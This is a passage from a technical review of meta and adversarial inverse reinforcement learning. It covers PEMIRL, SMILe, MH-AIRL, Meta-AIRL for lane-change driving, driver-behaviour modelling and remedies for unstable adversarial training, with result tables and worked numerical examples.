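The same reviewer questioned whether PEMIRL needs the information term. A discriminator that uses m can more easily distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrations, for example when the learner turns right in a context whose demonstrations all turn left. The policy must then use m as well, or the discriminator will keep distinguishing the two. On this argument, one could drop the term and let the gradients of the discriminator and the policy flow back into q. The result would resemble a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from that code, with AIRL doing the reconstruction.

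Both arguments hold, under different conditions. If contexts carry no information about the task, they don't help the discriminator, and training can settle in a state where every component ignores m. That state is not stable if contexts are already informative, because using them then improves the discriminator. Yu and colleagues wrote only that plain AIRL *could* ignore m, and their q was informative from the start if its imitation training had worked.

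In the PEMIRL paper's appendix, a new policy trained on the reward learned without the information term scored −39.2 in the maze with the moved barrier, compared with −14.1 for full PEMIRL and −29.1 for AIRL with no context. The appendix also varies the number of dimensions of m, with scores of −10.6 for one dimension, −14.1 for three (the true number) and −15.4 for five. Differences of about five points deserve little weight, since the main experiment gave −9.0 on what appears to be the same test, but the 25-point difference from the information term is much larger.

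This result supports keeping the information term in PEMIRL as it stands, but it does not rule out other ways to make a reward depend on its context. In the published algorithm, only the information term updates q, so removing the term also removes q's training signal. The reviewer's design would replace that signal with gradients from the discriminator and the policy. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) later isolated the effect of the context itself, using Arctic shipping routes.

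### SMILe and demonstrations grouped by task

A method close to the reviewer's proposal, *SMILe* (Scalable Meta-Inverse reinforcement Learning), appeared at the same conference. Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) also combined AIRL with a context, but they assumed that the training demonstrations come grouped by task.

SMILe's encoder turns a set of demonstrations into a context C that does not depend on their order. SMILe can combine several demonstrations, whereas PEMIRL infers its context variable m from just one. The discriminator D(s,a,C) learns to separate expert steps from learner steps in the same task. The policy also takes C as input, but only the discriminator's loss trains the encoder. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this arrangement because the discriminator receives data from both the expert and the learner, while the policy would have to learn what matters in a demonstration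 from its reward signal alone.

SMILe has no information term. Grouping demonstrations by task serves a similar purpose, because the discriminator always receives an expert's step together with demonstrations of the same task. In the junction example, it receives left turns paired with demonstrations from left-turning experts, so it can penalise a learner that turns right when given those demonstrations. SMILe's success suggests that an information term is unnecessary when demonstrations are grouped by task, but this evidence is indirect because SMILe and PEMIRL also differ in their training methods and benchmarks.

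SMILe saves simulation time by storing past learner steps for each task and training both the discriminator and the policy on samples from them. The policy learns by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that can use data from earlier policies. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. Correcting for this would require importance weights, which are hard to estimate. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues left them out because earlier researchers had found that training worked well in practice without them.

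The greatest difference for reward transfer is that SMILe produces only a policy. The learner's reward is the log-odds of a general classifier, which fade as GAIL's do, so training leaves no separate reward function. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues remark that imitation learning is a more accurate name for methods that recover only the policy. They consider matching the expert's distribution of states and actions to be the defining feature of maximum entropy IRL, and they tested SMILe on that basis.

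The SMILe paper compared its method with two forms of behavioural cloning. Meta-BC uses SMILe's encoder and policy but trains them to predict the expert's actions. Meta-DAgger can also ask an expert for the right action in states the learner visits, which makes it a much stronger baseline. "Without actions" in the table means that the demonstrations contained only states, so the discriminator classified pairs of successive states.

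| Test | Meta-BC | SMILe | SMILe, without actions | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed error, 4 thinned demonstrations per task | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.19 | – |
| HalfCheetah, speed error, 64 full demonstrations per task | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Walker, share of the gap to the expert closed | −0.40 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Ant classification, success rate | 50% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
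| Ant classification, no decision | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% |

In the HalfCheetah test, the robot had to run at the speed shown in one to four demonstrations. Training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and test speeds lay halfway between them. SMILe trained on four demonstrations per task, each reduced to every twentieth step, was more accurate than Meta-BC trained on 64 complete ones. In another test, a simulated ant had to walk to a point on a circle. SMILe got close to most of the new targets, while Meta-BC rarely did.

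The Walker test varied the dynamics between tasks. A two-legged robot had to work out how to walk from one demonstration by an expert trained under the new dynamics. In the table, 0 is the score of a policy trained only on the unmodified robot and 1 is the expert's. SMILe closed about 70 per cent of the gap. This lends some support to the NeurIPS reviewer's suspicion that a policy with a context can handle new dynamics if its training tasks vary them. But the demonstration came from the altered robot, an advantage PEMIRL did not have in the maze.

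The last test required SMILe to combine several demonstrations. Each task was a hidden rule that divides four-dimensional points into two classes. The ant saw two points, one from each class, and had to walk to one of two places depending on which class came first. One to eight demonstrations illustrated the rule. SMILe was right 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Meta-BC, which had learned to walk but not to classify. The 68 per cent is hard to judge because one to eight examples cannot determine a rule in four dimensions. One of the paper's reviewers suggested comparing SMILe with a simple linear classifier trained on the same examples (NeurIPS, 2019).

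That reviewer described the method as "AIRL with conditioning", called the cloning baseline weak, and wanted tests on tasks outside the training range. Another pointed out that the paper compared SMILe only with cloning, not with existing meta-IRL methods. So neither SMILe nor PEMIRL was originally tested against a strong competing meta-IRL method.

### Reusable skills for long tasks

A single context describes what an agent should achieve overall, but in a long task the right behaviour also depends on the current stage. A kitchen task may require opening the microwave, moving the kettle and flipping a switch, and other tasks may use the same steps in another order. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues added a second hidden variable for the stage in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method, MH-AIRL, learns from demonstrations without labels for tasks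 or skills.

The task code C stays fixed throughout an episode, while a skill code Z may change at every step. The policy's upper level chooses a skill given the state, the previous skill and the task, and its lower level chooses an action given the state, that skill and the task. Demonstrations from different tasks can then train the same skill.

To apply AIRL, Chen and colleagues treat the state and the previous skill together as an extended state, and the new skill and the action together as an extended action. The policy's probability of an extended action is the product of its two levels:

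π(Z', A | S, Z, C) = π_high(Z' | S, Z, C) · π_low(A | S, Z', C).

This product takes the place of π(a|s) in the discriminator, and the rest of AIRL carries over.

Both codes could go unused, so MH-AIRL has two information terms. For the task code it is the mutual information between C and the whole path, as in PEMIRL. For the skills it is the directed information,

Σ_t I(X_0:t ; Z_t | Z_0:t−1, C),

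where X_0:t is the path up to time t. Directed information counts only what the path so far reveals about the current skill. Ordinary mutual information would also count later steps, which an agent choosing a skill cannot see. Because the demonstrations have no labels, the algorithm alternates between two operations. It first uses its inference networks to fill in likely tasks and skills for each demonstration, and then trains the policy, discriminator and inference networks as if these labels were correct.

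Three of the four test problems used simulated robots with tasks in stages. For example, HalfCheetah had to reach half of a target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed. In the fourth, a robot had to complete four kitchen jobs in a set order. Humans provided the demonstrations for this problem, which covered 24 different sequences. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
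|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |
| MH-AIRL | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| Same method with GAIL in place of AIRL | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| MH-AIRL without the task code | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |

Removing the task code from MH-AIRL hurt performance most, and replacing AIRL with GAIL also lowered every score. MH-AIRL learned better policies than PEMIRL, SMILe and MAML-based behavioral cloning on all four problems, with the largest margins on Ant and Kitchen. However, the agent received the task's context variable directly at test time, so the scores measure how well it performs a specified task without testing how well it infers the task from a demonstration.

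Chen and colleagues also reused the skills without the recovered reward. MH-AIRL discovered four skills, one for each direction, from demonstrations of a point moving horizontally and vertically to 100 goals. The researchers then started ordinary reinforcement learning from these skills in two new mazes, where the only reward came from reaching the goal. The agent learned much faster than with two standard methods that started from scratch. The skills are partial policies, and reusing them helps as long as the agent's body still responds to its actions in the same way.

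The drawback is that the system has five networks whose training must be coordinated. After careful tuning, Chen and colleagues settled on one update of the discriminator for every three updates of the policy and ten updates of the inference networks. They used the same settings for all their tasks.

### Rewards that depend on a population

All these methods assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't react to its preferences. A taxi driver's best move depends on where the other taxis are, and modelling every pair of drivers soon becomes impractical. A mean field game simplifies the problem by assuming a very large population of identical agents. Each agent responds only to the mean field μ, the share of the population in each state. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal given μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows the policy.

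Researchers had already adapted AIRL to mean field games for populations with a single common reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) added PEMIRL's context variable, giving a reward f(s,a,μ,m) that depends on the state, the action, the population distribution μ and the context m. A version with full derivations followed in 2025. In one of the test games, an agent chooses at each step whether to go out or keep its distance. Going out leads to infection with a probability of 0.81 times the infected share of the population, so with 40 per cent infected the risk is 32 per cent. Being infected lowers the reward by 1, and keeping one's distance lowers it by m, which is 0.5 in some games and 1 in others. An observer who ignored μ could mistake the agents' response to a lull in infections for a change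 in their preferences.

The new difficulty is estimating the population's distribution for each context without knowing which context each demonstration belongs to. Chen, Lin and colleagues weight each demonstration by q(m|τ), the estimated probability that demonstration τ belongs to context m. If one demonstrator is infected at some moment and has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to context m, and another is healthy and has a probability of 0.6, the estimated infected share in that context is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. (Their printed formula omits the division by the total weight.) Since these estimates enter the reward, q affects how well the model matches the demonstrations. The algorithm therefore trains q on both the matching objective and the information term, whereas PEMIRL trains it only on the information term.

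They tested the method on the infection game and two others, one about the spread of malware and one about firms' investment in product quality, with two contexts in each. Over ten runs, the learned policies stayed close to the expert's in both behaviour and return. Two earlier methods for mean field games deviated much more because they can fit only one reward to demonstrations that come from two. Each game used the same two contexts for training and testing, so the experiments show that the method can sort mixed demonstrations but don't test whether it can infer a new kind of task.

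The last experiment used a month of yellow taxi records from part of Queens, New York, which the researchers divided into a grid of 100 cells. They assumed two contexts to represent drivers' preferences, such as for trip length. The learned policies raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4 per cent, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, compared with the best policy under an existing economic model. They also served 0.4 to 0.7 per cent fewer passengers, mostly on short trips.

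These gains come from a simulation, and the researchers calculated both profits with their own context-dependent profit function, a neural network. There is no record of drivers' true preferences to check that function against. The model also assigns a context to a whole game rather than to each agent in it. Drivers with different preferences are therefore modeled as separate populations, each responding only to its own density of taxis, although in Queens they compete for the same passengers.

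## Meta-AIRL and the lane-change experiment, 2021

PEMIRL and SMILe keep their weights fixed and adapt to a new task by inferring a context. Wang, Li and Chan (2021) returned to adapting the weights in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*. They were working on automated driving, and thought the setting was so changeable that modelling the distribution of tasks could be intractable.

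Gleave and Habryka had suggested that meta-learning AIRL's reward and policy together might help. Wang, Li and Chan did this and called their method Meta-AIRL. From here on, the name refers to their method.

### How Reptile finds starting weights

Like Gleave and Habryka's method, Meta-AIRL uses Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Reptile starts every training task from the same shared weights θ and trains on task i for k steps, which gives the weights θ_i. It then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the average result:

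θ ← θ + β · (1/n) Σ_i (θ_i − θ).

Here n is the number of tasks, and the meta-rate β sets how far the shared weights move. Reptile only compares the weights before and after the inner training, whereas MAML has to differentiate through that training. Reptile also doesn't need separate training and test data for each task.

With one gradient step per task, Reptile is the same as training on all the tasks at once. With more steps, the result is different. For the earlier tasks with losses ½θ² and ½ · 9(θ − 10)², and a step size of 0.1, Reptile settles at 9 with one step per task and at 6.1 with ten. With very many steps it settles at 5, halfway between the two optima, because training then reaches each task's optimum however steep the loss is. MAML's result for these tasks was 1.

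Nichol and colleagues also analyse small steps, each taken on a fresh batch of a task's data. The average update is then approximately the joint-training update plus a term that increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step that improves the fit to one batch also improves the fit to another. The weight of this term relative to the joint-training update is ½(k − 1)α, where k is the number of inner steps and α is the step size, so it is zero for a single step and grows with k.

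Reptile worked well for classifying images. It scored 50.0 per cent on the five-class test, compared with 48.7 per cent for MAML under the same conditions. In reinforcement learning, however, Nichol and colleagues had so far obtained only negative results, because joint training was already a strong baseline.

### The Meta-AIRL algorithm

Meta-AIRL applies Reptile to the discriminator and the policy together. Each round of meta-training has five steps:

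1. Draw several training tasks and give each one a copy of the shared discriminator and policy.
2. Run each task's policy and record its states and actions.
3. Update the task's discriminator 50 times to separate the expert's steps from the policy's.
4. Score the policy's steps with log D − log(1 − D), and update the policy once with TRPO.
5. After several repetitions of steps 2 to 4, move the shared weights towards the average of the tasks' weights.

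For a new task, the method runs steps 2 to 4 from the final shared weights, using the few demonstrations available.

The meta-rate is 0.5 for the discriminator network and 0.25 for the policy network. Suppose a discriminator weight starts at 0 and ends at 1.0 after training on one task and 0.4 after training on the other. The average change is 0.7, so the shared weight moves half that far, to 0.35. A policy weight with the same two results would move only to 0.175.

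Wang, Li and Chan favour the discriminator because it supplies the policy's reward, and they wanted it to be good as early as possible. They found that the unequal meta-rates made training more stable. They chose the settings by tuning on the training tasks but report no results for other values, so readers cannot judge how much each choice matters. They preferred Reptile to MAML because it avoids second derivatives, makes it convenient to take many inner steps and lets the two networks update at different frequencies.

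The 50-to-1 ratio also affects what Reptile can learn. Each discriminator takes at least 50 steps on a task before the averaging, but each policy takes only one step per repetition. The paper does not give the number of repetitions. With only one repetition, meta-learning the policy would be little more than joint training.

### Teaching a simulated car to change lanes

The experiment extended earlier work on a single driving style. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulated a highway with three lanes in each direction, where the surrounding cars might give way or overtake. The learner chose a gap in the neighbouring lane and decided whether to move across immediately. It had five actions, including lining up with the gap alongside and changing lanes, or dropping back towards the gap behind while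 staying in lane. Conventional controllers turned these decisions into steering and acceleration. The learner could also abandon a risky lane change and return to its original lane.

The expert was a rule-based program with full access to the models that governed the other cars. After 15,000 iterations, AIRL changed lanes successfully in 99 per cent of episodes, compared with 95.5 per cent for GAIL. TRPO trained directly on a hand-written reward reached only 46 per cent.

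Wang and colleagues then added driving knowledge to AIRL's function f. The added terms gave +15 for a successful lane change, −30 for a crash, −1 for entering another car's safety margin and +0.3 for moving sideways, and training adjusted the weight on each term. The success rate rose to 100 per cent. The total reward, measured by the separate hand-written function, rose from 17.6 to 22.1, against 24.2 for the expert. Adding the same terms only to the policy's reward helped very little, perhaps because the discriminator did not change with it. At the optimum, f plus the added terms must still equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The terms can therefore speed up learning, but they do not separate the reward from the advantage.

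The Meta-AIRL experiment used the same kind of decision and again had a 44-dimensional state, which included the positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes of the learner's car and its neighbours. The discriminator omitted the added driving terms. The main change was that the simulated experts now drove in three styles, which differed in the gaps they accepted, the distances they kept and how hard they accelerated and braked.

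Wang, Li and Chan meta-trained the model on the conservative and neutral styles for 2,500 rounds, with 3,000 demonstrations of each style, and kept the aggressive style for testing. The learner received between 5 and 50 aggressive demonstrations and made 10 update iterations before the researchers ran it for 300 episodes. Holding out the aggressive style was a sensible choice because a model that merely averaged its training styles would drive more cautiously than the neutral expert, and would have to change a good deal to match an aggressive one.

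The experiment compared Meta-AIRL with two alternatives. One was a model trained on both training styles together and then fine-tuned on the aggressive demonstrations. The other was ordinary AIRL, trained on the same demonstrations from random weights.

### Ten demonstrations of a new style

With about ten aggressive demonstrations, Meta-AIRL had a success rate close to 1, and both its success rate and its total reward were higher than those of either alternative. But neither measure shows whether it learned the aggressive style, since a cautious driver can also change lanes successfully.

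The better evidence comes from four measurements of how the car moved. For each, the researchers compared a histogram of the learner's test episodes with one of the expert's demonstrations by adding up the absolute differences in bar height. A sum of zero would mean the histograms were identical. Bar heights depend on the units and the width of the bars, so only numbers in the same row of the table are comparable.

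| Distance from the expert | Meta-AIRL | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | AIRL from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Meta-AIRL was closest to the expert on all four measures, with distances 27 to 56 per cent smaller than those of the pretrained model. The pretrained model did much better than random weights on maximum acceleration, but hardly any better on minimum acceleration, which measures the hardest braking.

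The comparison with the pretrained model matters most, because both models had learned from the same two styles. Wang, Li and Chan also argue that the model had not averaged the styles, because the three styles produced clearly different accelerations and speeds during meta-training. This evidence is weaker, because the curve for the aggressive style came from a model that had adapted to aggressive demonstrations, and an averaged model could also produce distinct curves after enough adaptation to each style.

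### How far the evidence goes

The total reward is a poor basis for comparing the models because Wang, Li and Chan calculated it by summing log D − log(1 − D), the learned reward that trains the policy. A weak discriminator that outputs 0.6 at every step gives its policy a reward of about 0.41 per step, or 24 over 60 steps. A policy that matches the expert perfectly scores 0 against an ideal discriminator. The paper does not specify whether the same discriminator scored all three models. The 2019 study avoided this problem by scoring its models with the same hand-written reward. The problem does not affect the success rates or the histograms, which do not depend on the discriminator.

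It is also unclear how many updates ordinary AIRL made, although Wang, Li and Chan state that it received the same numbers of demonstrations as Meta-AIRL. If it made only ten, that would be very few for a policy starting from random weights, given that AIRL had trained for 15,000 iterations in 2019. Its poor scores would then reflect a slow start and would not show what AIRL can eventually learn from ten demonstrations.

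Results from other fields give some reason to expect more from the pretrained model. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) used behavioural cloning to imitate policies on 154 variants of three simulated robots, with altered limbs, joints or friction. They compared first-order MAML with ordinary pretraining on the same data, each followed by the same fine-tuning. Pretraining did slightly better overall. Even a policy trained on only one standard version of each robot was nearly as good as the meta-learned one after ten demonstrations, with errors of 0.014 against 0.011 on Hopper and 0.030 against 0.028 on HalfCheetah, but it did much worse after one demonstration.

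*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that pretraining on many tasks, followed by fine-tuning, did as well as meta-reinforcement learning or better. That finding applies to distinct tasks, whereas driving styles are variations on one task. Xu and colleagues also found that pretraining can do worse than random weights in inverse reinforcement learning. Meta-AIRL's lead over pretraining is therefore plausible, but one held-out style is not enough to show that it holds generally.

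The experiment trains on two driving styles, conservative and neutral, and tests on a third, aggressive, which is the minimum for a claim about learning shared structure. If the styles differ mainly in boldness, the change from conservative to neutral already indicates the direction of the aggressive style. Drivers can also differ in ways that don't fit this scale, such as braking late but leaving large gaps. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, which matters for an adversarial method.

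The experts were scripts that followed fixed rules, which a human driver might not do. Ten demonstrations from one person could include both hurried and relaxed lane changes, and the learner would have to distinguish the driver's style from other variation. The training data were also sorted by style. Wang, Li and Chan motivate their work by noting that new driving data may have few or no labels, but their algorithm needs to know which demonstrations belong to the same task. PEMIRL does not need this information, but the experiment did not compare Meta-AIRL with PEMIRL or SMILe.

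The main result about behaviour still holds. After training on 6,000 demonstrations of two driving styles, a simulated car learned to change lanes reliably from about ten demonstrations of a third. Its speeds and accelerations were closer to the new expert's than those of either alternative. This is useful if there are many demonstrations of common driving styles but few of a particular driver.

### The reward remained untested

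Wang, Li and Chan list generalising both the policy and the reward to new tasks as a contribution, and they describe rewards as robust and transferable representations of a task. But their experiments test only how well the policy drives and how well the discriminator separates expert data from learner data. The discriminator's outputs moved towards 0.5 for both, as they should when the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, though this result is compatible with many different rewards.

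The form of the discriminator also makes reward transfer unlikely to work. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) attributes AIRL's portable rewards to its division of f into a state-only reward and a shaping term. Meta-AIRL doesn't divide f this way, so at best f learns the expert's soft advantage, which reproduces the expert's old choices even when circumstances change. After only ten updates on a new style, f may not have learned even the soft advantage.

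A suitable test would be to adapt the reward to ten aggressive demonstrations, freeze it, make the other cars less willing to give way, train a new policy, and measure its performance by the rules that defined the aggressive expert. The researchers did not run such a test. Reptile would not have prevented it, because Reptile can average the weights of any network, including a discriminator with a state-only reward and a potential.

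### AIRL on recorded traffic

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted maximum entropy rewards to recorded highway drivers, without using a discriminator. A separate reward for each driver modelled behaviour more accurately than one shared reward, which is evidence that personal styles matter on real roads. However, little data may be available for each person, an obstacle that Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues also identify in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*.

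Researchers have since trained AIRL on much larger collections of real traffic, though mostly to simulate drivers in general. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) used two sets of drone recordings, with about 127,000 trajectories in total, to train one shared policy that controlled all the road users in a simulation. On the larger dataset, vehicles collided in 0.38 per cent of cases with AIRL, compared with 14.7 per cent for behavioural cloning with a similar network. After ten seconds, road users were on average 7.1 metres from their real positions with AIRL and 7.8 metres with cloning. These results are averages over seven training runs.

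Konstantinidis and colleagues also had to deal with an incentive in AIRL's reward for the simulated car to crash. The discriminator usually recognises the policy's steps, so the average reward is negative, and the car can avoid further penalties by crashing and ending its episode. If the reward is −2 per step, completing 50 steps gives a total of −100 before discounting, but crashing after ten gives −20. An earlier model from the same group added a constant of 5 to the reward at every step, which changes these totals to +150 and +30. Since a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards, no single constant suits every experiment. The researchers therefore adjust the constant after each round to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

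On a previous AIRL driver model, this adjustment cut collisions from 1.09 to 0.67 per cent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent on the other, though positions became slightly less accurate on the second. The best target was 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other. Setting it too high made the driving safer but less realistic. The reward for these policies is therefore partly a design choice, and the weight given to survival does not come from the drivers. Meta-AIRL's episodes also end after a crash, and its published reward has no such constant, but its high success rates suggest that crashing early was not a serious problem there.

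The policy transferred only partly to new places. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained it on recordings mostly from Germany and tested it on recordings from Germany, China and the United States. The average position error was 12.6 metres, against 8.3 metres for a policy trained on the second dataset, while the collision rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.51 per cent. The experiment tested transfer of the policy, not of a frozen reward. In their 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues still list unstable training among the problems of adversarial driver models, and warn that learned rewards may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities.

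Some researchers interpret the rewards AIRL learns as drivers' preferences. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) uses AIRL to map the states that drivers seem to like or avoid, with and without another car close behind them. The model reproduced the drivers' speeds and distances well. But a tailgating car also changes the likely consequences of braking, so the two maps can differ even if the driver's preferences are the same, unless the method removes the shaping term.

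### Other ways to adapt to a personal style

Later work on merging supports the idea that meta-learning can speed up adaptation to driving styles. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) trains a policy to merge among drivers with different styles. The policy needed about ten gradient steps to match one trained for the test task, fewer than a pretrained policy needed. However, the pretrained policy had been trained on only one other task, which made it a weaker baseline than a model trained on all the training styles. The method also uses a known objective instead of inferring one.

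People can also state their preferences directly. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses a language model to choose reward weights from a scene description and an instruction in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style. An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. This method needs no demonstrations to set the reward, but it can express only preferences that the designers' reward terms cover.

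The later work closest to Meta-AIRL's goal of quickly adapting AIRL to individual people came from robotics. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLAIR, which keeps a library of policies for different styles. When someone gives a new demonstration, FLAIR first imitates it with a weighted average of the existing policies' actions. For example, if a topspin policy in table tennis would raise the paddle by 10 centimetres and a slice policy would lower it by 5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise it by 4. FLAIR tries random weights and keeps those whose behaviour is closest to the demonstration. If the best mixture is not close enough, FLAIR trains a new policy with AIRL and adds it to the library if it does better than the mixture.

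On simulated control tasks, finding a mixture took 77 per cent fewer episodes than training an AIRL policy to the same quality. That figure excludes three of the ten AIRL policies, which had not reached that quality after 10,000 episodes.

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues also tested FLAIR with human participants. One person taught a robot arm four table tennis strokes, and 28 others then demonstrated their preferred stroke five times each. They watched the robot's attempts in random order and rated them on questionnaires. FLAIR's best mixtures scored 66.9 for playing the stroke well and 96.6 for matching the person's style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies trained from scratch. The advantage in style was modest but statistically significant.

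These ratings are more direct evidence of personal adaptation than the results from Meta-AIRL's scripted drivers, but both concern behaviour rather than reward transfer. FLAIR does learn rewards, and it divides each into a part shared by all styles and a part specific to one style. Its designers acknowledge that these rewards, like AIRL's, keep changing during adversarial training, and that the system could therefore forget styles it had already learned.

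## Unstable training and its remedies, 2018 to 2026

In AIRL, the best discriminator and the best policy each depend on the other. The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. In practice, both networks take small steps, and steps that improve each network's own objective can move the pair further from the solution.

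### Two players and a product

The simplest example needs only two numbers. One player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The only solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both follow their own gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x.

The new squared distance from the solution is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)², which simplifies to 1.01(x² + y²) because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by about half a per cent per step, or by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. The players spiral outward, circling the solution about once every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it.

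A pull towards zero does reverse it, even if it acts on only one player. If the second player also subtracts 0.05y at each step, a pair that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 is at 14 per cent of its original distance from zero after 100 steps.

Imitation adds its own causes of instability. The discriminator can become accurate before the policy has learned anything. The reward keeps changing during training, so estimates of long-term value go out of date. Some algorithms save simulation time by reusing samples from earlier versions of the policy, which may no longer reflect how it behaves. The sign of the reward can also favour long or short episodes, regardless of what the expert did.

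### A discriminator that becomes accurate too soon

An untrained simulated runner falls over, so a classifier can soon distinguish its steps from the expert's perfectly. The classifier then gives nearly the same output for a slightly better attempt as for a worse one, so the runner's policy gets little guidance.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much information about its input the discriminator can use. An encoder turns each input x into a noisy code z, and the classifier receives only the code. Training enforces

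E[KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c,

where E(z|x) is the code's distribution, r(z) is a fixed bell curve and I_c is the limit. The left side is an upper bound on the mutual information between input and code. Perfect classification takes one bit, so a lower limit forces some mistakes and turns a sharp boundary between the classes into a gradual slope. The weight on the constraint rises when the code carries too much information and falls when it carries less than the limit.

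In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to copy a single motion-capture clip. The experiments also tested a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply with its input. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians over three runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
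| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL, bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL, both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck helped most on acrobatic motions and made little difference to running. Peng and colleagues then added it to AIRL and tested reward transfer. Each method learned a reward in one maze, and a new policy used that reward in a mirrored version. The scores are means and standard deviations over five runs.

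| Source of the reward | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL, noisy encoder without a limit | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the simpler maze, a gradient penalty alone worked as well as the bottleneck. In the harder, S-shaped maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty, but combining the penalty with the bottleneck matched the expert. Peng and colleagues credit the information limit, because removing it lowered the scores in both mazes. In the S-shaped maze, however, the drop from 74.0 to 62.3 was small compared with the variation between runs, so the noisy encoder may account for much of the gain. The results still show that steadier training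 can improve the reward as well as the policy.

### Rewards that lengthen or shorten episodes

Most implementations treat all rewards after an episode ends as zero. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent gains by prolonging the episode, whereas log D is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose a learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's steps, so D is 1/2 and GAIL's reward is log 2 = 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is log 3 = 1.10. The backward step never occurs in the demonstrations and earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the detour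 has a higher return (2.44) than the direct route (1.78).

AIRL's log-odds would heavily penalize the backward step. Early in training, though, the log-odds are mostly negative, which creates the incentive to crash that Konstantinidis and colleagues later found in simulated traffic.

Because of the bias towards long episodes, a constant reward can produce movement that looks competent on Hopper. Kostrikov and colleagues reached about a third of the expert's return there with an untrained discriminator.

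Their remedy is an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state in both the demonstrations and the learner's data, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. The return from the last real step becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

If the learner falls over early and the expert does not, the absorbing state distinguishes the learner from the expert and gets a low reward. This lets the method learn a value for the end of an episode, which ordinary AIRL cannot do. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, using 600 human demonstrations given through a virtual-reality headset. GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, whereas the corrected method learned quickly.

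### The cost of reusing old samples

Kostrikov and colleagues also stored every past step and trained the discriminator and policy on samples from this store. This cut interactions with the environment by a factor of ten on average. Like SMILe, their method does not use importance weights.

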